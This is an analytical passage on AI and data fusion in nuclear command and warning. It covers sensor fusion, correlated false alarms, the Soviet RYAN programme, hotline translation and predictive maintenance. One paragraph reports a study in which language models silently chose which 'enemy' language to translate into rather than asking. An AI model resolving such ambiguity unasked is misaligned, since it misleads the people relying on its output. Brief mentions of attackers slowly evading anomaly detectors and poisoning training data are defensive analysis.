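The Air Force had delivered CBC2 to every NORAD air defence sector in the United States and Canada by September 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024). In the same financial year, its own test centre postponed an operational assessment because of "software immaturity", according to *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, a summary by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. SAIC, the contractor that integrated the system, gives a more positive account in *Air Force Cloud-Based Command and Control Takes Flight*, advertising more than 800 data feeds and decisions six times faster. After a competition lasting several years, the Air Force has since chosen SciTec, the developer of the FORGE missile-warning software, to supply CBC2's data fusion. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SciTec selected to provide data fusion backbone for Air Force* describes the system as helping operators assess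 missile threats as well as aircraft.

Data fusion for air defence is therefore in service. Fusion of missile-warning data through CBC2 is safer to label "in development", because public sources include a plan and a general description but no announcement that the feeds are connected. Sources that cite Pathfinder as a current system are probably describing a prototype that CBC2 has replaced.

### The 2026 synthesis engine

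In September 2026 DIU asked companies for more ambitious software (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Defense News). It would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of threats in space and from missiles. The results should reach a display within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

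DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, states that existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects, which is the association problem. It also calls for a tool that can find "hidden patterns" and predict threats' behaviour, far beyond what human analysts can manage. That stretches the idea of a tool with one defined task, because estimating a position from two radars is a very different job from predicting what an adversary will do next. A test of one provides little evidence about the other.

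DIU requires transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where each piece of data came from. Companies must also document their models and training data for government evaluation. A proven ability to validate a model against representative operational test cases is an advantage in the competition, but not a requirement. Automated retraining while the software is in use is also an advantage, though earlier test results may not apply to a retrained model.

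The alerts could support an analyst who makes the decision, a person who supervises and can step in ("human on the loop"), or a fully automated workflow. A confidence score that prompts an analyst to look again is fairly harmless. Calibration matters much more if the score passes directly to another program, because no one reviews it first.

Proposals were due on 24 September, and DIU does not appear to have announced a winner. The three companies named in DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) are working on a separate project, Hydra. The synthesis engine is at the earliest stage of "in development", and the project description does not mention nuclear forces. Its builders may also struggle to get the data. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* identifies overly restrictive classification as a significant obstacle to sharing command data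 across the US military.

### What a second sensor is worth

The hypothetical warning system described earlier produces an average of one false alarm a year and one true alarm about every 1,000 years, so any given alarm has a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. Suppose the system gains a second sensor that confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and only one in 1,000 false alarms.

Confirmed true alarms a year = 0.00099 × 0.99 ≈ 0.00098

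Confirmed false alarms a year = 1 × 1/1,000 = 0.001

Share of confirmed alarms that are real = 0.00098 / (0.00098 + 0.001) ≈ 50%

One independent confirmation raises the probability from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent, whereas a tenfold improvement in the first sensor's classifier raises it to only 1 per cent.

If the second sensor instead confirms one false alarm in ten, confirmed false alarms rise to 0.1 a year. Only about 1 per cent of confirmed alarms are then real (0.00098 / 0.10098), so the second sensor's agreement is weak evidence of an attack, even though it still catches 99 per cent of attacks.

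The second sensor doesn't have to be a bad one for this to happen. It may still err only once in 1,000 on unrelated events, while some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that fools both:

| False alarms with a cause that fools both | False alarms the second sensor confirms | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 90 | 8% |
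| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 | 1% |

If even one in 100 false alarms has a cause that affects both sensors, most of the benefit of combining them is lost. Both sensors might compare tracks with the same faulty library of missile signatures, or run the same software. A satellite alert might direct a radar to a location and cause it to accept a weaker echo than usual. The sensors may also detect a real but harmless object, like the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, and adding more good radars would not help because they would detect it too.

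Infrared telescopes and radars measure different things, so the sunlit clouds that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 would not have affected a radar in the same way. The American two-sensor requirement benefits from this physical difference, but common software can reduce that benefit. SciTec wrote FORGE's processing for the infrared satellites, is designing the digital upgrade for the ground radars, and now supplies the fusion software for CBC2. Whether these products share code or signature data is not public. If they do, one mistaken assumption about a new missile could affect all of them.

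Fusion can also keep an officer from learning that the sensors are no longer independent. An officer with separate reports from a satellite unit and a radar station can telephone both and ask what each has seen. After fusion, the officer has one track and perhaps one confidence score. If the program wrongly treats the sensors as independent, it will display 50 per cent where the right figure is 1 per cent, and nothing on the screen will show the error.

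A similar error occurs when the same data reaches the fusion centre by two routes. Suppose a radar station uses a satellite's estimate to refine its own track and sends the result to the fusion centre, which already has the satellite's estimate. The program then counts the satellite's data twice. Two independent readings, each with a typical error of 1 kilometre, combine to give an error of about 0.7 kilometres. If the program treats a reading and its copy as independent, it also calculates an error of about 0.7 kilometres, though the real error is still 1 kilometre. A program can use provenance records to recognise repeated data. Engineers can also choose weights that assume the worst about shared errors, but this makes the track less precise.

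Testing whether a second sensor's false alarms are independent of the first's is much harder than testing one sensor, because each trial requires a false alarm from the first sensor, which happens just once a year. Testers can lower the first sensor's threshold to collect false alarms faster, but the extra ones will be weaker and may have different causes from those that occur at the normal threshold.

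### Launchers and submarines in images

Image recognition can be used to find weapons before they are launched. A developer trains a model on satellite images in which analysts have marked objects such as mobile missile launchers. The model then marks likely launchers in new images and gives each a confidence score.

The model measures how closely a pattern of reflected light or radar pulses resembles its training examples. The ground truth (the answers that developers treat as correct when they score the model) is usually an analyst's label on an old picture. A state can check the labels for its own vehicles, but rarely those for a rival's launcher in a forest. "95 per cent accurate" may therefore mean only that the model matches analysts' labels 95 per cent of the time, and it will repeat any mistake that they make consistently, such as taking a good decoy for a launcher.

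Searching a large area also produces many false positives. Suppose 50 launchers are somewhere in 50,000 square kilometres, which the program divides into five million squares of 100 metres a side. If it finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags one empty square in 10,000, it will mark 45 launchers and about 500 empty squares. Analysts can check 545 squares far more easily than five million, but more than nine in ten of them will contain no launcher. Nets, tunnels and cloud will also hide some launchers.

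Submarines in port are relatively easy to count because they are large and tie up at known piers. A program can compare images taken a week apart and report that two of four submarines are gone. They may have left on patrol, moved to another base or entered a covered dock. If they did go to sea, analysts can't tell why from the images alone. A government might send out extra submarines because it is planning an attack, or because it fears one and wants to protect them. Launchers that leave their garrison are just as ambiguous, since crews also disperse for training and an image may not show whether a launcher carries a live missile.

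VanHerck described a general version of this in 2021. In GovernmentCIO Media's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission With Rapid Distribution of Data*, he spoke of machines that count the vehicles at a command post, detect changes, direct sensors to the place and alert an analyst. He said a series of military experiments had demonstrated such capabilities, which puts them "in development" for homeland defence. He did not tie them to nuclear warning. Directing more sensors at a suspicious place is sensible, but it also makes the program's findings depend on what it flagged earlier. It will have more pictures of those places, so it will find more there than at sites it has not flagged, even if the activity is the same.

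### Forecasting from many indicators

A forecasting tool combines many indicators, most of which mean little individually. The military may cancel leave, officials may work late and aircraft may move to other bases. The developer weights each indicator by how much more often it should occur before an attack than at other times. The tool adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and sends an alert if the total passes a threshold.

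Suppose five indicators are each three times as likely in the weeks before an attack as in ordinary weeks, and the starting chance of an attack is one in 10,000. If the indicators are independent, observing all five multiplies the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raises the chance to about 2.4 per cent. But a large military exercise may produce all five at once. If they nearly always occur together, observing all five is little more informative than observing one, and the chance is only about 0.03 per cent. This is the second-sensor problem again, made worse because a long list of indicators looks like a lot of evidence.

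Sensors can accurately record activity such as aircraft movements or lights being on, but inferring intent from that activity depends on the developers' assumptions. There has been no nuclear exchange to supply ground truth, so developers must set the weights by judgement, or train a model on conventional invasions and assume that preparations for a nuclear attack would look similar.

### RYAN, 1981 to 1989

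The Soviet Union tried this on a large scale from 1981, when its intelligence services went on alert for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. They began a collection programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". A CIA study (1997) traces RYAN to a belief within the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, that the balance of world forces was turning against the Soviet Union. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) presents 233 pages of translated files from the East German Ministry of State Security, the Stasi, whose foreign intelligence branch worked with the KGB on RYAN until 1989.

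The Soviet leadership had a practical reason to want earlier warning. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) reconstructed the timings in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report partly declassified in 2015. By 1983, new radars and satellites had increased the warning time for an intercontinental missile attack from about 13 minutes to about 30. Then NATO deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. PFIAB adds that the missile's actual range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from there, though Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

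Part of RYAN ran on a computer. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes PFIAB's description of a model with a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements. According to PFIAB, the Soviets were "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare.

The East German files describe the people involved in RYAN in more detail. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) summarises several days of talks with a KGB delegation under Major General Shapkin. The KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN, including 50 for a new division that would watch the indicators around the clock. Officers abroad had tasks in five areas: politics, the military, the economy, civil defence and intelligence services. They reported monthly, or at once if something was urgent. The KGB did not show these officers the list of indicators, partly for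 secrecy and partly so that they would not just repeat its language.

Computer-based assessment was still on the list of topics for further consultation in August 1984, and Shapkin warned that computer projects could fail without a realistic plan. This is hard to reconcile with the leadership already relying heavily on a computer model. Perhaps the model and the indicator watch were separate parts of the programme, and Wolf's note mostly concerns the watch. The declassified record does not show how much the computer's output affected anyone's judgement in 1983.

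Shapkin understood some of the statistical problems. He warned against being deceived by the number of Western measures and the indicators that pointed to them. He noted that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without setting off every indicator. He therefore listed only the steps that a surprise attack would require. This makes missing an attack less likely, but it does not reduce false alarms if an exercise requires the same steps.

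In November 1983 NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive lists features that Soviet observers could have mistaken for preparations for a real nuclear attack, including new release procedures and a move from the permanent war headquarters to the alternate one. The United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence for a larger exercise that included Able Archer. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board heard that some aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. An intelligence collector could have reported all of this accurately and still given the impression that NATO was preparing to attack.

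RYAN's sources were not independent of one another either. KGB headquarters had given its officers in the United States extensive orders to find evidence of an imminent attack, so alarming reports from several of them might all have been prompted by the same orders. The FBI told PFIAB that some American double-agent operations had also passed on material that could be read as a sign of plans for a pre-emptive strike.

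Historians still argue about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The CIA study concludes that the fears were closer to genuine than to propaganda. PFIAB thought the scare was real for at least some leaders, though it called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence. It strongly criticised the American estimates of 1984, which had played down the scare with great confidence despite little intelligence about what Soviet leaders intended. Like Moscow, Washington had drawn a firm conclusion about intent from a record of activity.

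PFIAB recommended that analysts stop forcing such evidence into a single judgement. For the war scare it set out three explanations: Soviet leaders were bluffing to slow the American military build-up, they were exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle and a poor economy, or they truly feared an attack. Analysts should give each explanation two weights, one for its likelihood and one for the danger of wrongly rejecting it. If Washington had wrongly believed the fear was real, it would probably not have done anything to make war more likely, but if it had dismissed a real fear, it might have gone ahead with provocative exercises or troop movements that set off the Soviet warning system.

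## Translating and sorting messages

Images and radar tracks show what a rival is doing, but much of the evidence about its intentions is in words. In intelligence analysis, language software goes through intercepted calls, cables, speeches and news, and picks out a few items for people to read. In a crisis, it could also translate the few messages that governments send each other. A mistranslation is more likely to do serious harm in a message from the Kremlin than in one news story among thousands.

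Mishra and Reiner write that language-processing systems "could be and often are applied" in NC3 to analyse communications and to assist in crisis communications. They say modern systems can pick up subtle changes in wording that might indicate a new alert status. They name no system used for either purpose. Their wording also combines the claim that such systems could be used in these ways with the claim that they often are, and each claim needs its own evidence.

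### From a recorded call to an analyst's desk

An intercepted phone call passes through up to four steps. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. A learned model proposes words that fit the sound and uses the neighbouring words to choose between candidates that sound alike. It does worst with noise, names and jargon, which are all very common in military radio traffic.

A translation program, trained on large numbers of sentences, then writes the English a word or part of a word at a time. It chooses each piece to fit both the source and the English already written, so the result usually reads smoothly even where the source was garbled. A sorting program then gives the text a topic or an urgency score, and texts above a cut-off go to a person for final review.

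Suppose an officer on a noisy line says "we will not move tonight", and the first program transcribes it as "we will now move tonight". The translation of that sentence may be perfect. The sorting program gives it a high score because it reports a movement, and the analyst receives an urgent message with no sign of the error. If the first program instead transcribes "now" as "not", the report of a real movement gets a low score and nobody reads it.

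Small error rates add up across the steps. Say an agency records 10,000 calls a day, of which 20 matter. If each of the three programs handles 95 per cent of those 20 correctly, and one error is enough to lose a call, then 20 × 0.95³, or about 17, reach an analyst. If the sorting program also flags one in a hundred of the other 9,980, the analyst reads about 117 calls instead of 10,000. But the 9,883 calls that nobody reads include about three that matter. A linguist who listened to 200 random rejects a day would find a lost call about once every two weeks.

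*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much machine translation reduced a model's accuracy on a later task. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used speeches by members of the European Parliament to predict how they had voted. It was right 84.2 per cent of the time with the original speeches, and 78.1, 76.4 or 75.8 per cent of the time with machine translations, depending on the translator.

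### Documented tools

The US State Department has used this kind of sorting. Its *AI Inventory* (2024) lists models in the department's cable system that extract names and topics, score sentiment and suggest recipients. Another tool, TOPIQ, estimates the probability that a document belongs to each of several topics and leaves the interpretation to an analyst. A third, trained on 2.2 million labelled tweets, scores sentiment and attaches a confidence interval. A tool trained on tweets could easily misjudge a foreign ministry's statement, where "serious concern" may be a strong warning.

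According to Nextgov's *Blinken spotlights role of AI in diplomacy* (2024), Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that diplomats could already use AI to translate and synthesise news in hundreds of languages.

None of these uses is part of nuclear command. The closest public finding is still McDonnell and colleagues' on translation at Russia's National Defence Management Centre, and it does not cover the centre's nuclear functions. Intelligence agencies seldom describe how they process intercepts, so the lack of a named system is weak evidence either way. Language processing is publicly known to be used in diplomacy, but its use in nuclear warning is unconfirmed.

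### Why the hotline uses two languages

Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the Washington–Moscow hotline, Moscow sends messages in Russian and Washington sends them in English. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters, which print text sent over a telegraph line. These teleprinters use the sender's alphabet. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the recipient translates the messages, and the two countries decided against a telephone.

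In *The Hotline* (Richardson, 2009), Craig Bell, the hotline's chief translator from 2004 to 2008, argued that written messages are better than calls. An interpreter on a call hears each sentence once and, by Bell's estimate, conveys only 80 to 85 per cent of it, and the speaker cannot control what is left out. A translator can reread a written message as often as necessary, and colleagues can check the translation. Writing also forces an angry leader to slow down.

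Crypto Museum, a website about the history of cipher machines, explains that hotline messages are sent in the sender's own language to avoid miscommunication and allow extra time for interpretation. The sender chooses words in a language it knows fully. Hotline translators in Washington work only from Russian into English, which Bell considers far more accurate than the reverse. The recipient also keeps the original, so anyone who doubts a translation can make another.

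For test messages, one translator on Bell's team wrote a draft, the next shift reviewed it and the chief certified it. For a real message, the duty translator's first draft already goes to the president without waiting for review, so a correction may arrive after the president has begun to react.

Good translation cannot remove ambiguity that the sender intends. In a declassified memorandum about such a link, the CIA warned that states in a crisis often keep their intentions ambiguous on purpose. One side might use the link to demand clarifications that the other did not want to give. Bell is more optimistic and describes crisis messages as generally straightforward. But even a plainly worded message can leave the reader unsure what the sender will do.

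The Moscow Times' *50 Years Later, U.S.-Moscow Hotline Still Relevant* reports that presidents had used the text link more than 15 times by 1990 but have preferred phone calls since then. During the 2008 war in Georgia, Bell interpreted, on a different line, for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in calls with the chief of the Russian General Staff. A couple of times, Bell reluctantly corrected or clarified the Russian interpreter's version to prevent a misunderstanding. Software that interprets live calls would need some way to make such corrections and clarifications.

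### Forms and free text at the risk reduction centres

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle more routine traffic. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) trace them to a 1983 proposal for a round-the-clock watch for events that could lead to nuclear incidents, made by a working group under US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. The American centre has had a direct line to the Russian armed forces since 1988. It exchanges the notifications that arms control agreements require, such as those for missile launches.

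The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center's (NRRC) language rules resemble the hotline's. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, a web page from around 2012, explains that the United States always sends messages in English and the recipient translates them. A treaty requires an officer qualified in Russian to be on duty at all times. Officers rank incoming messages by urgency and phone the most urgent ones to military and intelligence agencies before a typed version is ready.

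Most notifications follow fixed formats with agreed wording, so a computer can translate some of them. If field 3 of a form always holds a missile type and field 4 a date, the program needs little more than a list of permitted entries. According to the State Department page, translation software, some of it probably written in-house, already assisted the officers. Machine translation of standard forms has therefore been in use for more than a decade.

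Free text is harder to translate. On 11 September 2001, after the attack on the Pentagon had cut normal military communications with Russia, the centre told Moscow that American forces had moved to a higher alert level, DEFCON 3, and added, "This is not directed at Russia". A translation that dropped the "not" would have reversed the meaning. The centre's officers worked in six languages in 2020, according to the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. Hammer (2023) reports in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* that the centre was experimenting with machine translation in case it needed a language it could not staff day and night. This report therefore lists the newer translation tool as "in development".

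Hammer also found that Russian messages arrived in a mix of Russian and uneven English. When the Russians write in English, they can make mistakes, and the Americans may have no Russian original to check the message against.

The mix of messages has also changed. Russia sent more than 1,000 a year, overwhelmingly under the New START arms control treaty, until it suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Much of the traffic that a simple program could translate has therefore stopped, and messages sent in a crisis would probably not follow a standard form.

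### Negation, obligation and ambiguity

Recent models rarely lose a plain "not" in translation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small open models on 216 sentences, each in an affirmative and a negated version, in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. A stronger model judged whether each translation was affirmative or negated. The translations almost always matched the original, though slightly less often for negated sentences. The team didn't rely on standard quality scores because earlier research had found that these often miss a reversed meaning. Scores that count matching strings of letters are likely to miss it, since "we will launch" and "we will not launch" share most of their strings.

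But the test sentences were the easier kind, because Nguyen and colleagues left out verbs such as "think" and "believe" and any sentence whose negation could apply to different parts of it and so translate differently between languages. A translation can also keep the "not" and still be wrong. The German *Sie müssen nicht antworten* means "you need not answer", but a word-for-word version, "you must not answer", turns a permission into a ban.

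Words of obligation can also mislead a sorting program. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that language models overwhelmingly classified sentences containing "must" or "have to" as obligations, even when no obligation existed. The experiment involved judgement rather than translation, but a sorting tool with the same bias could take "this must be a mistake" for a demand.

Translation programs have more trouble with ambiguity than with negation. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had more than 50 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Hedged wording tended to lose nuance, and deliberately ambiguous sentences consistently scored low. Translation quality also correlated strongly (0.86) with the amount of web text in a language. Chinese, French and Korean are in the best-supported group, so lower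 quality would mainly affect languages outside the nuclear rivalries.

Ștefan and Nisioi (2026), in *PolERo*, studied evasive answers in 3,574 exchanges with Romanian presidents. When a reporter asked whether forests were a matter of national security, one president called them a matter of national spirit. In their study, machine translation kept the basic content of such answers but distorted cues that separate one kind of evasion from another. The Romanian annotators also found these distinctions hard, agreeing on deflections at only 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

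A model may also settle an ambiguity without asking. For *We're Cooked!* (2026), researchers asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of an "enemy", "aggressor", "neighbour" or "coloniser", without naming the language. Across 15,680 responses in 17 languages, the models generally picked a language rather than just declining or asking which one was meant, and the Chinese models tended to do so without comment.

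None of these experiments used threats between governments. They tested elements of a threat separately, and the results were much more reassuring for negation than for hedging and ambiguity.

### A warning that loses its condition

Suppose Moscow sends this sentence during a dispute over reconnaissance flights:

*Pri prodolzhenii polyotov my primem otvetnye mery.*

Its literal translation is "*pri* continuation of flights, we will take response measures". *Pri* can mean "in the event of", but it can also mean "during" or "with".

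| Reading of *pri* | English version | What Washington might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| In the event of | If the flights continue, we will take countermeasures. | Stopping the flights should prevent them. |
| During | As the flights continue, we will take countermeasures. | Moscow has already decided. |

A Russian reader would almost certainly take it as a condition. If a program translates it using the second reading, the English is just as fluent. A sorting program may then give the sentence a higher urgency score, because the translation announces an action instead of warning of one. A summary for a busy official might shorten it to "Moscow will take countermeasures", which leaves out the condition and the hint that Washington could avoid the countermeasures by stopping the flights. A check for lost negation would miss the error, because the original contains no "not".

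### Speed, coverage and a second reading

Machine translation could save several minutes on a page of Russian by producing a draft in seconds, and far more when no qualified linguist is on duty. Large volumes of intercepts would often go unread without it. The gain is smaller for crisis messages. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, for example, the United States used the hotline to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements. In a crisis lasting days, saving a few minutes probably matters less than translating a condition in a message correctly.

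An automatic checker could look for serious errors but may miss the subtle ones. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) tested language models as checkers of English–German translations, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best model scored 0.97 on a set built largely from artificial errors. On a set with subtler changes of meaning, the best score was 0.51, even after extra training. These were older models, and newer ones may well do better. Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that both people and models have difficulty marking translation errors in detail.

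It therefore makes sense to show the original beside the translation, along with any other reading that would change what the recipient should do. A Russian-speaking officer could spot the problem with *pri* in seconds. A president who reads no Russian would at least know that two readings exist and could ask Moscow which one it meant. To find such cases, a program could produce ten translations and compare them on points such as conditions, negation, deadlines and who is to act. If seven translations used "if" and three used "as", the program would show both versions.

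However, agreement among seven out of ten translations does not mean there is a 70 per cent probability that Moscow meant "if", because translations from one model, or from models trained on similar text, can share a mistake, just as two sensors can share a cause of false alarms. Alternatives also take time to read, and people may choose the version they expected. If every message has five alternatives, readers will soon stop looking at them. With thousands of intercepts, it may be more practical to let the analyst replay the few seconds of audio behind a crucial word.

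The old hotline rule, that each government sends messages in its own language and the recipient translates them, still works well when the recipient uses translation software. If the sender translated by machine and sent only the result, the recipient would have a fluent text but no original to check it against.

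## Monitoring equipment and predicting failures

Translated messages, warnings and launch orders all depend on working radios, computers, cables and power supplies, some of them older than the people who maintain them. Monitoring software looks for signs of current faults, while predictive maintenance tries to predict which equipment will fail soon. American forces report some impressive results from predictive maintenance on helicopters and jets, but the evidence for nuclear systems consists largely of contracts, requests and proposals. Two equipment failures in American nuclear command, in 1980 and 2010, are documented well enough to consider what such software would have changed.

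### From a reading to an alert

Anomaly detection means flagging data that differ from a normal pattern. Take a power supply that should deliver 48 volts to a radio. During a month of ordinary running, a monitoring program records an average of 48.0 volts, with readings typically about 0.2 volts above or below that. Those two numbers are its model of normal behaviour. When a reading of 47.1 volts arrives, the program calculates how unusual it is:

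Anomaly score = (48.0 − 47.1) / 0.2 = 4.5

If the threshold is 4, the program sends a technician an alert.

When ordinary readings follow a bell curve, about one in 16,000 will score above 4 by chance. That is rare for one power supply, but a station that checks 2,000 readings every minute makes 2.88 million checks a day and would get about 180 false alerts. The usual remedy is to send an alert only after a reading has stayed out of range for several minutes. This removes most random noise but also delays every true alert.

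Some faults show up only in combinations of readings. It is normal for a radio cabinet to reach 40 degrees on a hot afternoon with its fan at full speed, and for the fan to run slowly on a cold night. But if the cabinet is at 40 degrees and the fan is running slowly, the fan controller is probably faulty. An engineer can write a rule for that pair of readings, but not for every pair among 2,000. A model trained on recorded readings can learn many of these relationships.

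A learned model can completely miss a slow decline. If the model updates its average every month and a power supply loses 0.05 volts a month, each month's readings look almost the same as the last month's. The anomaly score due to this drift stays around 0.25 while the supply falls from 48 volts to 44 over 80 months. A fixed lower voltage limit, one of the simplest written rules, would catch the decline.

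A high anomaly score means only that something is unusual. In a crisis, crews switch on backup radios, move aircraft and send far more messages than usual. Because of this distribution shift, a model trained on quiet years may flag much of the activity, and alerts would then peak when staff have the least time to investigate them.

### Network faults and intruders

The same method works for a network, with delays, lost messages and error counts as the readings. The pattern of alerts can also help locate a fault. If messages from a command post reach stations A and B but not C and D, and only C and D depend on a certain relay, technicians should probably check that relay first.

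Intrusion detection looks for attackers instead of faults. A rule-based detector compares activity with a list of known attacks, so it misses new ones. An anomaly detector compares activity with the network's normal behaviour, so it can catch new attacks, but it also flags harmless changes such as software updates. An attacker can try to evade an anomaly detector by moving slowly and imitating ordinary traffic. A detector that learns what is normal while an attacker is already inside the network will learn to treat the attack as normal.

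Nuclear networks may be easier to protect this way than office networks, because much of their traffic is fixed types of message between known stations. That regularity also makes written rules more effective. If a link should carry only 40 kinds of message, for example, a program can block everything else.

Official support for the idea is fairly vague. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested on a panel that AI could find trends in cybersecurity data and help to show what adversaries were doing. Participants in a workshop summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) thought AI could help verify the identity of senders and signals, but they also worried about data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts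 the data a model learns from. These uses of AI are proposals.

### Choosing a path for an order

On the same panel, Major General Ty Neuman, who directed strategic plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, proposed that AI find "the fastest and most secure pathway" for sending the president's order to a bomber or missile crew. He argued that a human operator could not do this because signals would be going in 100 directions and some might be compromised.

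Finding the best path is a solved problem when the delay and reliability of every link are known, and programs have used written rules for it since the 1950s. The program must also estimate whether an enemy has compromised a link, which is much harder. An attacker who controls a link will try to make it look healthy, and may jam the others so that the program chooses it.

Some invented figures show what the choice involves:

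| Route | Delay | Chance that the order arrives intact |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 2 seconds | 90% |
| Land line | 5 seconds | 97% |
| Relay aircraft | 20 seconds | 95% |

The program cannot choose the best route until somebody decides how much extra delay to accept for each percentage point of reliability. But if the order goes by all three routes, and they fail independently, the chance that none of them works is 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.05, or about 1 in 6,700, compared with 3 in 100 for the most reliable single route. The United States already sends Emergency Action Messages over several routes at once, so a program that chose only one would make delivery of a short launch order less reliable. Path selection makes more sense for traffic that is hard to duplicate, such as a video conference, or for deciding which extra routes to add. It would be safest to let the program add or reorder routes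 but never remove one, because then a false report of a compromised link could not cut anyone off.

Neuman also said that a human must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data. But if, as claimed, no operator could work out the safest path, an operator will also struggle to notice when the program picks a bad one. Authentication codes let the recipient check that an order is genuine and unaltered, whatever route it took, but not whether an enemy has delayed other copies. A submerged submarine that can only receive cannot report that nothing arrived. The proposal has no public programme behind it, so this report also classes it as "proposed".

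### From failure records to a work order

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) divides maintenance into three types, using a tyre as an example. Reactive maintenance replaces the tyre after it bursts. Preventive maintenance replaces it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and past records to replace it shortly before it would fail. GAO notes that predictive maintenance does not always need AI.

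The process starts with records of which units failed, when, at what age and why. An analyst uses these to calculate the hazard rate, the chance that a working unit will fail in the next period. If 100 units are working on 1 March and two fail during the month, the hazard rate is 2 per cent a month. Sorting the records by age often shows how the rate changes over a unit's life. Many kinds of equipment fail more often when new, because of manufacturing defects, then fail less often for years before they begin to wear out. If the hazard rate is 5 per cent in the first year and 1 per cent in the fifth, replacing a unit in its fifth year with a new one as a precaution makes a failure more likely.

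A hazard rate describes a group. To estimate the remaining life of one unit, the program adds that unit's own readings. An ageing capacitor, for example, lets more unwanted variation through to the equipment it supplies. Say this variation has reached 20 millivolts, rises by 2 a month and causes trouble at 50:

Remaining life = (50 − 20) / 2 = 15 months

If the true rise could be anything from 1.5 to 3 millivolts a month, the unit has between 10 and 20 months left. A replacement part takes eight months to arrive, so maintainers should order it within two months. The final step is a work order that names the unit, the job and the deadline.

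Mistakes can enter at each step. A technician may record a failed power supply when the real cause was a loose connector, and the model will then learn to predict failures in good power supplies. Records from an air-conditioned depot may not apply to a damp silo. Some parts also fail without warning, so the program has no trend to extend.

### When three wrong flags in four are acceptable

Return to the 100 units, of which two fail each month. A model catches 80 per cent of the coming failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound units:

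| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to fail | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Sound | 4.9 | 93.1 | 98 |
| Total | 6.5 | 93.5 | 100 |

Only 1.6 of the 6.5 flags, about one in four, are correct. Unlike a false alarm of an attack, a wrong flag may waste no more than a morning of a technician's time.

Suppose an unexpected failure costs $20,000, a planned repair $5,000 and an inspection $1,000. Without the model, two failures a month cost $40,000. With it, the monthly bill is:

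0.4 × $20,000 + 1.6 × $5,000 + 6.5 × $1,000 = $22,500

The model saves money when the extra cost of an unexpected failure, compared with a planned repair, is at least four times the price of an inspection. If each inspection requires a convoy to a remote silo and costs $4,000, the 6.5 inspections cost $26,000 and the avoided failures save only $24,000, so the model loses money even though it is just as accurate. A commander might still want it, because money is a poor measure of the harm caused when a radio fails during an attack.

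Inspections can also cause faults. If opening up a fault-free unit damages it one time in ten, the 4.9 wrong flags cause about one new fault every two months, which cancels nearly a third of the benefit.

The result also depends on technicians inspecting flagged units before replacing them. If they replace every flagged unit, they use 6.9 units a month, including the 0.4 that fail without a flag, instead of two. That might be fine for truck tyres, but if the unit is a missile part that its manufacturer stopped making in the 1980s, the remaining stock would run out more than three times as fast.

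### Results from helicopters, jets and ships

The best individual cases come from aircraft. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and the responsible commander told GAO that the detection may have saved two lives. The Navy and Marine Corps found cracked and contaminated bearings in their H-1 helicopters, and estimated that replacing them early prevented 29 emergency landings. The Army credits predictive maintenance with preventing four serious accidents, and with avoiding $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years. The Air Force reported saving $5 million in two years on ten B-1 bombers.

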